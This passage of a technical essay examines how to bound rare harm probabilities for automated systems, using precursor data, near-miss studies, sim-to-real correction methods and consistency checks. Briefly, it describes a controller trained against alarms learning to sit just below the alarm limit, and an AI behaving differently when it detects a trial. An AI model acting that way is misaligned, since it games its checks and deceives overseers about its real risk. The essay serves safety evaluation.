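| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8,200 years | 82 years |

Even excluding 10⁻⁴ would leave the model's figure of 10⁻⁶ a hundred times below anything the record had established.

Pooling many plants is the only way to get that many days of data in a reasonable time, and it works only if the plants are alike. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) defend pooling for nuclear reactors because most belong to the same generation, come from a few vendors and face similar hazards. By then, the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. If each had a 10⁻⁵ chance of core damage per year, the expected number of such accidents would be 0.15, with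 an 86% chance of seeing none. There were five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is an average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Wheatley and colleagues warn that this average doesn't apply to a particular site, or to the present day, because reactors have become safer. But even if there had been no accidents, 15,000 reactor-years would only have excluded frequencies above 2 × 10⁻⁴, by the rule of three.

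The rule is easier to satisfy for single components, because engineers can test them instead of waiting for real events. The plant's model gives the relief system a 1% chance of failing to cope. If engineers test it 300 times under realistic pressure and it always works, they can rule out a failure probability above 1%. The tests might take a few months, whereas waiting for 300 real activations would take about 8,200 years. However, the tests would miss some causes of failure, such as a mechanic leaving the system switched off.

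### A precursor from the maintenance records

All the precursors so far came from the model's own list of levels. Suppose somebody instead searches the maintenance records for any occasion when the alarm and the relief system were disabled together.

Suppose mechanics wrongly disable both systems on about one day in 500, and a colleague's check before the equipment returns to service catches the mistake 19 times in 20. The mistakes that get past the check are the maintenance errors in the example, which happen on about one day in 10,000. The mistakes that are caught do no damage, but somebody usually writes them down. In 2,000 days there should be about four such entries, and the chance of at least one is about 98%.

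The world model has no event that disables both systems, so it predicts that none will occur. A single entry recording one is enough to show that the model is missing something. Counting releases over the 2,000 days has an 82% chance of missing the mechanism, while counting events that disable both systems over the same period has only a 2% chance of missing it.

Four entries alone don't give the release probability, because it also depends on how often the check fails. An engineer might guess that it fails between one time in 100 and one time in five. With four mistakes in 2,000 days, the release probability would then be between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ a day. This range is wide, but even its lowest value is 20 times the model's figure and above a guardrail threshold of, say, 10⁻⁵, so the estimate would settle the decision.

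### Nuclear precursor analysis

The longest-running program of this kind is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) Accident Sequence Precursor program, where the harm event is severe damage to a reactor core. In 1978, an outside review of the first big reactor risk study recommended that the NRC make more use of operating data. The NRC started the program in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and still runs it.

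The data on nuclear precursors depend on mandatory reporting. US nuclear plants must by law report failures of safety functions and certain other events. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), compliance is almost total because the NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. For the first study, analysts went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

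Analysts put each candidate event into a risk model of the plant, a large set of fault trees and event trees. If the plant lost its outside power supply, for example, they set the model to assume that loss and compute the probability that core damage would have followed. If a pump was out of order for three months, they compute how much this raised the probability of core damage over those months. An event usually qualifies as a precursor if the result is at least 10⁻⁶. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year in which plants filed 165 reports, screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

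To get an overall figure, the analysts add up these conditional probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Travers (1998), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, compared the result with the risk estimates that the plants' owners had made:

| Estimate | Core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Precursor index, average for 1992–97 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
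| Precursor index, lowest and highest year | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Owners' risk models, average | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Owners' risk models, lowest and highest plant | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

So the index was about a fifth of the models' average. Travers called the two consistent to within an order of magnitude and found no sign that the models underestimated the risk across the industry. Travers also said the precursor results were "not sufficient to verify" the models. The precursor analysis did not cover every route to core damage, could count some risks twice, and had little data on individual kinds of event. A few events can make up most of the total. According to Hunter, two of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the risk.

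A precursor index can match the model's probability even when both are wrong, because observed events replace only the early factors in the product. The later factors come from a risk model, so the index also omits any mechanism that the model lacks. In the chemical plant example, each of the five alarms has a modelled chance of 0.04 × 0.01 of ending in a release. Adding these chances and dividing by 2,000 days gives 10⁻⁶, exactly the model probability, but both figures are about 100 times too low.

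The NRC has probably learned more from the individual events than from the index. Travers reports that about 15% of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved events or conditions that the owners' models did not specifically include. Three of the five precursors in 1997 involved failure mechanisms that the models did not explicitly include. In one of these, a low water level in a storage tank damaged two emergency injection pumps. Wheatley and colleagues, citing a later NRC report, say that the NRC's own models did not capture 30% of the precursors between 2000 and 2010.

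The NRC had checked its plant models against the owners' models and found that their core damage frequencies differed by no more than 15 to 20%. Two sets of models can evidently agree closely on the total frequency even when one of them omits events that keep happening at real plants. An omitted event may contribute little or a great deal to that total, so the omissions do not mean that 30% of the risk was missing.

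The NRC also looks for the kind of coincidence that matters at the chemical plant, where two or more pieces of safety equipment are out of action at the same time, whether through failure or planned maintenance. Its analysts call such events "windowed" and search a plant's other reports for them. In August 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to both reactors at North Anna in Virginia. One reactor's steam-driven feedwater pump was out of service for testing at the time, and one of the other reactor's emergency diesel generators then failed. NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* puts the probability of core damage under these conditions at 3 in 10,000. It lists "partial validation" of risk assessment practice among the program's aims, which seems an accurate description.

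### Near misses on the road

Core damage is so rare that the NRC can hardly ever check the final step, from precursor to accident, but road crashes are common enough for researchers to check whether near misses predict them.

The largest recent study, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), compared hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. About 18 times as many stretches had hard braking as had reported crashes. That wider coverage makes the measure appealing, because a quiet road may need years to accumulate enough crashes for a reliable estimate.

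Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both Virginia and California, after adjustment for road type, number of lanes, ramps and other features, but the size of the effect differed greatly. Li and colleagues relate the crash rate to the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural ones, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70% more crashes in Virginia and only 5% more in California. They suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain this. An engineer who used the Virginia relationship to estimate crashes from braking in California would get badly wrong answers. The study also compared recent braking with crashes from previous years, so it did not test whether braking predicts later crashes.

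The details of the precursor also matter. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites 2021 work by Hunter and colleagues on eight junctions with traffic lights. They found a strong rank correlation between hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line and rear-end crashes over four and a half years.

Li and colleagues mention two conditions that earlier researchers set for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Researchers can establish the correlation statistically, but they need to know how crashes happen to judge whether the causes are similar. At the chemical plant, 99% of releases have different causes from the pressure alarms, so they don't meet the first condition. If the owner halved the number of alarms,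 the release probability would fall by about 0.5%.

A more ambitious approach estimates the crash rate from near misses alone. Researchers measure the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, to fit a curve to the most extreme near misses and extend it to a time of zero, which is a crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) explains that this requires no crash records and cites studies in which it predicted crash frequency better than regression did. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), counting near misses below some threshold does not give the probability of a crash, and extending the curve is meant to provide it. The review describes how Anis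 and colleagues did this with measurements from automated vehicles' own sensors on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The extension to zero is a guess about a tail, like those that worried the simulation workshop. It assumes that crashes are near misses that went a little further. That is plausible for a driver who brakes slightly too late, but a driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake at all, and even many near misses between attentive drivers are poor evidence about how often drivers fall asleep.

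Automated driving adds a further difficulty, because replacing the driver can change the relation between minor and serious events. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues of Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles. Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower, and its rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower. If somebody had estimated Waymo's injury crash rate from its police-reported crashes, using the human ratio between the two, the estimate would have been more than twice the real rate. That error overstates the harm, but the same method could understate it for the next system. The mix of crash types changes too. In a later comparison over 56.7 million miles, crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Precursor data from the plant's human operators may therefore not apply to its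 automated controller, and data from one version of the controller may not apply to the next.

### Precursors that share the model's blind spots

One objection to the whole approach is that people who use the model to choose precursors will look only for events the model already includes, as with the plant's alarms. The usual reply is to choose some precursors without the model, as with the maintenance records, and the NRC's procedure allows this. Most of its screening criteria list specific failures, but NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) includes one that admits any event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage.

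That reply is sound as far as it goes, but the blind spot can return when events are scored. Suppose an analyst finds the four maintenance entries and uses the plant's world model to estimate how dangerous each was. In the model, gas escapes on a day with both systems disabled only if a disturbance occurs and the pressure then rises, so the probability of a release is at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The real figure is one in 20. The model's scores raise the plant's index from 10⁻⁶ to at most 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still about 17 times lower than the correct value of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ obtained with the real score. A screening rule that drops low-scoring events could discard the entries altogether.

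According to Sattison, if analysts can't map a noteworthy event onto the risk model, the model may be inadequate. Such events are not unusual. The NRC's report on 1990 listed 28 precursors and another 53 events that were potentially significant but impractical to analyse, or that lacked the necessary information. Anyone judging a harm probability should ask for the equivalent list of unanalysed events, because a missing mechanism is more likely to turn up there than among the events that fit the model.

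Finding a gap can also lead to improvements in the model. While analysing a 2017 transformer failure at the Clinton plant in Illinois, NRC staff revised how the plant's model treated the systems that depend on compressed air, and corrected minor errors in its event trees. After such a revision, the old data are no longer held out, so only later events can test the new version.

### Accidents that skip the usual stages

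Some disasters happen without first going through the stages that people have been counting. Wheatley and colleagues used precursors to estimate core damage frequencies for several regions. Their estimate for Japan, South Korea and India together is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year without the events of March 2011 at the two Fukushima plants. Those events, caused by one tsunami, add 12.1 × 10⁻⁴, which makes the estimate nearly ten times as large. They accept that their method may not fully capture rare accidents beyond what a plant's designers planned for.

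Counting the harm itself does cover these accidents. A release by any route ends the run of quiet days, so the rule of three bounds the combined probability of all routes, including those nobody has thought of. But the bound is very loose. At the plant, precursor data can support a low figure for the known route, but the only bound that covers the other routes is the 0.0015 from 2,000 quiet days.

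Accidents without warning may also be rarer than they seem. Wheatley and colleagues say that precursors exist for all the major nuclear accidents. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and affected several reactors at once. Specialists now regard it as a precursor of Fukushima, but they underrated its importance for risk models until recently. This is somewhat reassuring, but precursors are much easier to recognise after the accident. An analyst in 2000 would have had to pick out the Blayais flood from many other odd events.

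### When people respond to near misses

Operators usually respond to near misses by making changes. This is the best reason to collect precursors, but it makes them harder to use as statistics. The precursors from 1969 to 1979 gave an estimated core damage frequency of 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, and those from 1980 and 1981 gave 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Sattison reports that the analysts credited more reliable systems and added protection, in a period when the NRC was ordering many changes after Three Mile Island. Using the 1970s figure for the early 1980s would have given an estimate about 14 times too high.

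The remedy is to keep a dated record of changes and use only data from after the last important one. But if the chemical plant introduces a second check on its mechanics' work, the four old entries no longer describe the plant, and the count of 30,000 clean days restarts from zero. An AI controller that its developers update every month may never build up a long record for any one version.

Responses to precursors can also break the link between precursor and harm. If the owner penalises staff for every entry in the maintenance log, they will soon make fewer entries but no fewer mistakes. Sattison lists fear of repercussions among the barriers a precursor program must deal with. Similarly, if developers train a controller to avoid alarms, it may learn, without anyone intending it, to hold the pressure just under the alarm limit. The alarm then stays off, but a small disturbance is more dangerous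 than before. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some precursors out of the training objective and using them only for testing.

### Harms with no recorded precursor

The records may contain nothing about some harms, sometimes because nobody has looked. Of the 90 precursors between 2009 and 2018 in which the NRC found equipment in a degraded condition, 23 involved conditions that had lasted at least ten years, and nine of those dated from the plant's construction. The plants' records did not show these conditions during that time. Inspections and deliberate tests can find such faults, which is a reason to do both before relying on a clean record.

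There may also be no precursors to find yet, because the system is new or the harm requires abilities that no earlier system had. Better records don't help much then, because a safe system and one that has not yet met the conditions for disaster will both produce a precursor count of zero. The analyst can still test the parts of the path that exist today, such as whether the relief system works or whether the controller responds properly to a failed sensor. The analyst should label every other factor in the product "rests on the model", even if that is most of them.

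## Correcting simulated estimates with real trials

Real data can show that a world model is wrong, and can also correct its estimates. If engineers have measured how much a model overstates a controller's success rate, they can subtract the difference. Roboticists do this because real trials are slow and expensive, while simulated ones cost almost nothing. Their best methods give a bound on real performance that holds even if the simulator is poor. These methods work well for failures that occur every few dozen trials, but for catastrophes they add almost nothing to what the real trials alone would show.

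### Running the same cases in both

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that pairs real trials with simulated ones. Suppose the plant's engineers want to know how often the controller settles a disturbance within ten minutes. They draw 10,000 disturbances at random from the kinds that occur at the plant and run them all in the world model, where the controller settles 90% in time. They then pick 100 of the 10,000 at random and provoke the same disturbances at the real plant. The controller settles 80 of these 100 in time at the plant and 88 in the model. The average difference is −0.08, so the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82.

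In general, let Y be the real result of a case and S its simulated result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. With n paired cases and N simulated cases in all,

corrected estimate = (1/n) Σ (Y − S) + (1/N) Σ S,

where the first sum covers the paired cases and the second covers every simulated case. On average, the first term equals the real mean minus the simulated mean, and the second equals the simulated mean. The simulated mean cancels, however wrong it is, and leaves the real one.

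The simulator's quality affects only the width of the interval. The variance of the estimate is roughly

(variance of Y − S)/n + (variance of S)/N.

Suppose the model's results differ from the plant's on 12 of the 100 paired disturbances. The 95% interval then extends about 0.066 either side of the estimate, slightly less than the 0.078 from the real trials alone. Now suppose the model's result for each disturbance is a coin toss. Its average is 0.50, the average difference is about 0.30, and the corrected estimate still centres on 0.80. But the model's results now differ from the plant's half the time, so the interval extends about 0.13 either side, and the engineers would do better to use the real trials alone.

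Running more simulations shrinks only the second term of the variance. The first term depends on the number of real trials and on how well the simulator predicts individual results. If real and simulated results have the same variance, pairing them gives a more precise estimate than the real trials alone only when their correlation is above 0.5.

SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials if scores have known limits, the cases are drawn independently from the conditions of interest, and the engineers choose at random which cases to run for real. Badithela and colleagues tested it on a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and then had to do the same with other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187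 from the real trials alone. Adding the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by about a quarter.

Another test of SureSim used a more general robot model, with mixed results. With four starting positions for the object, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim gave no reduction. Even with 50,000 simulated runs, the interval could not be narrower than the 60 paired trials allowed. One weakness of the experiment is that the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, while the proof assumes that both come from the same distribution.

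*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the simulated results by a weight, which can be close to zero if the simulator is uninformative. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of the real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, so even a bad simulator does not increase the variance. The stronger the correlation, the fewer real trials engineers need for an interval of a given width. But they have to estimate the best weight from the same few trials. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from this method can miss the true value too often, and that adding simulated runs can make this worse. Luo and colleagues note that measuring rare extremes is also critical, but that their method is not meant for this.

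Pairing matters even more when the simulator is a learned world model. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the model may predict the wrong outcome, and the program that scores the outcome may misjudge it. Paired real trials measure the combined error if somebody judges the real outcomes correctly.

### Betting on the real outcomes

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, object that matched pairs can be hard to obtain, or impossible if nobody can reproduce the real conditions in simulation. Their method needs no pairs and uses the simulators only to decide how to bet on the real trials.

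An engineer can test whether a robot's true success rate could be 0.5 by imagining a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the rate is higher. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5. If the rate is 0.5, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. After 16 successes in 20 trials, the gambler has 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 41 dollars, so the engineer can reject 0.5. The engineer repeats this test for every possible rate, with bets in either direction, and keeps the interval of rates for which no gambler has yet reached 20 dollars.

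Good bets reach 20 dollars sooner and give a narrower interval. Chen and Weng start with a bank of simulators, each supplying a mean and a variance. Before every real trial, the algorithm averages these, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier trials well, and uses the result to set the stake. A bad bank widens the interval, but the interval stays valid because bets against the true rate are fair whatever the stake. The engineer can also check the interval after every trial and stop at any time. The method assumes that the real trials are independent draws from one distribution, that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the algorithm fixes each stake before the outcome is known.

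The tests used artificial data and three robots: a humanoid following movement commands, a four-legged robot recovering from a push, and a wheeled robot with an arm lining up a peg with a hole. The intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. That comparison excludes SureSim, which applied only to the humanoid, the one robot with paired simulations. Chen and Weng had no matching simulator for the other two robots, so they used a bank of made-up distributions. The intervals still narrowed, so some of the gain probably comes from betting well rather than from information about the robot.

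### Bounding the model's error in every state

SureSim and the betting method both estimate an average over cases. A simulation-gap function instead gives a limit on the model's error for each state and control input. Engineers can then design a controller that works despite any error within that limit.

In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) run a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator for one time step from each point on a dense grid of states and inputs, and record how far apart the results are. They train a neural network so that its output is above every recorded difference, then add a margin to cover the states between grid points. The margin relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the difference can change from one state to the next. For a small wheeled robot with two position coordinates, collecting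 the data and training the network took about a day and a half.

In that version, the detailed simulator always gives the same result from the same state. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, allow for randomness by running it 1,000 times at each grid point and bounding the error in the average result. This requires a limit on the variance as well as the Lipschitz constants, and they estimated both from data. A controller designed with an earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs of a TurtleBot, another small wheeled robot, while the new controller hit none. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for a pendulum. It covers only the average path, so any single run may stray from that path.

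In both papers, the function measures the gap between a model and a simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues leave comparing the model with real data to future work. Their guarantee applies to the real robot only if the detailed simulator is close to reality, which is the assumption that needs validating. "Every state" also means only the states the model can represent. The plant's world model has no state in which a mechanic has disabled the alarm and the relief system, so no grid would include one.

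### Dejavu

Developers may not want to try a controller in the real world until they know it is safe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes Dejavu, a method for replacing a working, safe controller with a candidate trained in simulation. The candidate does not act in the real environment until it passes the method's test.

Dejavu uses importance sampling to test the candidate controller on real records of the old one. If the old controller took an action with probability 0.5, and the candidate would have taken it with probability 0.6, that step gets a weight of 1.2. Multiplying the weights along a run gives how much more or less likely the run would have been under the candidate. Averaging how often the old runs broke a safety rule, with each run weighted this way, estimates how often the candidate would break one. A betting method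 like the one above turns this estimate into an upper bound, and the candidate replaces the old controller only if the bound is below a set limit.

The simulator is only used to train candidates, so a poor one makes more candidates fail or need more real data to pass, but doesn't change the test's error rate. Tangri and Calliess also limit the risk over an endless series of replacements. In the simplest version, the first test gets 1/2 of the permitted error probability, the next 1/6, then 1/12, and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller is at most the permitted total, which was 10% in their experiments.

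The guarantee requires a safe controller to start with, independent runs under unchanging conditions, and candidates trained without the records used to test them. It also assumes that the weights never exceed a known cap. Dejavu lowers any weight above the cap to the cap, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. If no weights exceeded the cap, they would average 1. After capping, the averages in the three test systems were 0.98, 0.92 and 0.80, so the assumption did not fully hold.

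Dejavu was tested on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot steering around hazards, and a walk across an icy grid. It met its safety guarantee in all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. But the "real" environments were also simulations, with different settings from the ones used for training. The safety limits were loose too. A running robot that broke the speed limit at every step would have had a violation score of about 100, and the permitted average was 5. Even so, Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million "real" steps on that robot. Violations also counted for 1% less with each step that passed, so one after 1,000 steps counted about 1/23,000 as much as an immediate one, which would make the score a poor measure of catastrophic harm.

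### The limit for catastrophes

Suppose the plant's engineers apply the paired design to the 2,000 quiet days. They replay each day's conditions in the world model and find no release there either. Every difference is zero, so the corrected estimate is still 10⁻⁶. The variance formula also gives zero for the correction, which makes the estimate look extremely precise. A simulation that contains no releases produces the same false precision.

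Let d be the probability that the model and the plant disagree about whether a day has a release. After n days without a disagreement, the rule of three excludes only values of d above about 3/n, which is 0.0015 for 2,000 days. The real probability can exceed the model's by as much as d, so the bound is

10⁻⁶ + 0.0015 ≈ 0.0015.

They could have got this from the quiet days without a model. A model probability of 10⁻⁹ would give the same bound.

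Betting has the same limit. To reject a release probability m, the gambler bets on quiet days. If they bet the most they can without risking debt, each quiet day multiplies their money by 1/(1 − m). They can reach 20 dollars within 2,000 quiet days only if m is at least 0.0015, however good the simulators are. Dejavu needs about twice as many trials because it caps each bet at half the largest possible stake. With that cap, certifying a harm probability below 10⁻⁶ per run with 95% confidence would take at least six million runs, or more than 16,000 years at one run a day.

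No method can avoid this without further assumptions. A bound that holds for every simulator must also hold for one that leaves out the harm altogether, and such a simulator agrees perfectly with every harmless trial. Engineers with good reason to trust their simulator can reasonably believe a lower estimate, but that estimate depends on their trust.

### Which failure rates are within reach

The methods do help when failures are common enough to appear in the real trials. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, work out how much. They use a cheap classifier to reduce the number of runs needed from an expensive grid simulator, and note that their estimator is algebraically the same as the one behind the paired design. The arithmetic therefore also applies when the simulator is the cheap predictor and the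 real trials are the expensive part. For rare events, the share of the variance that a yes-or-no predictor removes approaches

recall × precision,

where recall is the share of harmful cases that it predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that come true. In their tests, the best classifier removed about 60%.

Without a predictor, estimating a probability p to within 10%, at 95% confidence, takes about 400/p trials. The formula gives these approximate numbers of real trials:

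| Recall and precision | Variance removed | Trials if p = 0.01 | Trials if p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 0% | 40,000 | 400 million |
| 50% each | 25% | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 90% each | 81% | 7,600 | 76 million |
| 99% each | 98% | 800 | 8 million |

A good simulator can make a programme of real trials practical when the failure rate is around 1%, but not when it is one in a million. The plant's world model includes only one of the ways a release can happen, which accounts for about 1% of real releases, so using the model could reduce the variance of the estimate by at most about 1%.

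Adding the maintenance error to the model at its true rate would hardly help. Iyanda and Arief prove that the model can reduce the number of real trials only up to a limit, which depends on how well the observable conditions predict when the event will happen. If mechanics make mistakes on unpredictable days, a model can have exactly the right probability of a release and still not predict which days will have one.

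With a few hundred real trials, the methods work for failure rates down to about 1%. Data from a large fleet of similar machines might extend that to one in 1,000 or lower. At the plant, engineers could use the methods to correct the estimates for the controller's response to disturbances, or for the relief system's 1% chance of failing to cope, and put the corrected figures into the chain of probabilities. This would improve the estimate for the known route to a release but not for routes outside the model.

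### When deployment differs from the trials

All the guarantees about real performance assume that the trials resemble deployment. If a fraction ε of deployed cases are of a kind that the trials never included, the harm probability could exceed the bound by as much as ε. For the plant, with a bound of 0.0015, unfamiliar conditions on 1% of days could raise the worst case to about 0.0115 a day. Such conditions could arise if the engineers bring in a new raw material or the experienced mechanics retire. An AI system may also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a trial.

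Dejavu allows for one kind of change, a switch to a new controller, but only if the old controller sometimes took the actions the new one would take. If the old controller never opened a certain valve, its records contain no examples of opening it to reweight. The same problem arises when an AI system proposes something nobody has done before. There may also be no population of similar cases to sample from, because the action will happen only once.

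Engineers cannot run real trials of the most dangerous actions, because a failed trial would be the catastrophe, but they can run similar tests. They could fill the plant with nitrogen instead of the toxic gas and let the pressure rise to see whether the relief system can handle it. However, mechanics who know that the gas is harmless may not work as they usually do. Engineers could also let the controller recommend actions while a human operates the plant. This would show whether the controller would have done anything obviously dangerous, but not how it would respond to the consequences of its own actions.

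## Checking that models and answers are consistent

Even where real trials are too dangerous, an analyst can check whether world models and their answers contradict themselves or each other. The three checks take little effort and require no record of what happened in the real world. Failing each one proves something different.

| Check | How to run it | What a failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model well formed? | A program steps through the model and confirms that the probabilities of what can happen next add up to 1, that some run reaches every state, and that no run gets stuck | The model as written has a fault, so its harm probability is unreliable |
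| Are one model's answers coherent? | The analyst asks related questions separately and tests the answers against the laws of probability | At least one answer is wrong, but not which |
| Do several models have the same structure? | A program pairs up their states and actions, then compares what can follow what | The models describe the situation differently, though each description may be reasonable |

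Checking that a model is well formed is a kind of verification, and it can occasionally expose a missing mechanism. If a programmer had added a state for a maintenance error to the plant's world model but forgotten to connect it to the rest, no run would reach that state, and the check would report it. In the example, nobody added such a state, so the plant's model is well formed.

### A coherence test on the plant

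The world model gives a release probability of 10⁻⁶ a day. If days are independent, the probability of at least one release in a year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁵ ≈ 3.65 × 10⁻⁴,

and an analyst who asks the model for the annual figure should get this number. Even if days are not independent, the annual probability can't exceed 365 × 10⁻⁶, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. An answer of 1% a year would therefore prove that one of the two answers is wrong. A much lower answer than 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ could still be right if releases came in clusters.

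The analyst can also ask for the probability of each stage. Since every release in this model passes through all four levels, the product of these probabilities must equal the direct answer, and it does. A further test splits the days into those with a disturbance and those without:

0.05 × (2 × 10⁻⁵) + 0.95 × 0 = 10⁻⁶.

The faulty model passes all of these tests, as would a model that included the maintenance error, with an annual probability of about 3.6%. Any simulator that computes all its answers exactly from a single probability distribution will pass, whichever distribution it uses. Coherence is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be correct.

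The answers can be more informative than the fact that the model passed. The last test requires the probability of a release on a day without a disturbance, which is exactly zero in the model. An engineer who sees that zero may well ask whether anything else could cause a release.

Coherence tests can find more inconsistencies in a system like LawZero's Predictor, where a neural network answers each question separately. Suppose such a system puts the chance of a release at 10⁻⁴ a day when asked directly, but gives stage probabilities that multiply to 10⁻⁶. These answers are strictly consistent, since the stages cover only one route to a release and the total probability must be at least as large as that route's. But the analyst should find out where the other 99% comes from. It may be a mistake, or the network may have learned from accident reports that plants can fail in other ways. In the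 second case, lowering the direct answer to match the product would discard the better estimate.

### Consistency checks for forecasters

Researchers developed these tests for models whose answers nobody can check directly, because the event hasn't happened yet or because the model is better at the task than any human. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

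Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people do. Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling doesn't change either side's prospects, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. On 200,000 such positions the evaluation usually changed little, but on about 0.09% it moved by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did. A very strong system can evidently still make rare, severe mistakes, and random checks may miss them.

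GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80% in 11% of cases, and it seriously violated Bayes' rule in 59%. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, the error rate for opposites fell to 3%, but serious disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also had mixed effects. Violations fell by 15% overall, but those involving an event and its opposite rose by 46%. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the others.

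Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test all the laws of probability together. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and de Finetti's theorem shows that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave 0.40 and 0.3833 for two separate ranges of a stock's return, but 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. Someone who bet on both parts and against the whole would be sure to gain 0.033, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

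Incoherence depended heavily on how the questions were asked. It almost disappeared when one model received all 14 questions about a stock in a single query. It could rise tenfold when the questions were asked separately with an irrelevant remark added, such as a non-expert's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Someone testing a harm predictor should therefore ask each question in its own session, with the sort of context the predictor will be given in use. If the answers agree within a single session, the model may have adjusted each one to fit the others.

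For small harm probabilities, it makes more sense to check consistency by the ratio between the probabilities that two answers imply. Suppose a predictor gives 10⁻⁶ for a release today and 0.9999 for no release. The second answer implies a release probability of 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the first. Yet the guaranteed profit is only about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per unit, no more than rounding to four decimal places can produce. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a logarithmic measure that is more sensitive near 0 and 1, but this pair still scores only about 8 × 10⁻⁵, well below the paper's failure threshold of 0.01. The pair would fail only if the second answer implied a release probability of about 1% or more.

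### How far consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
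| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

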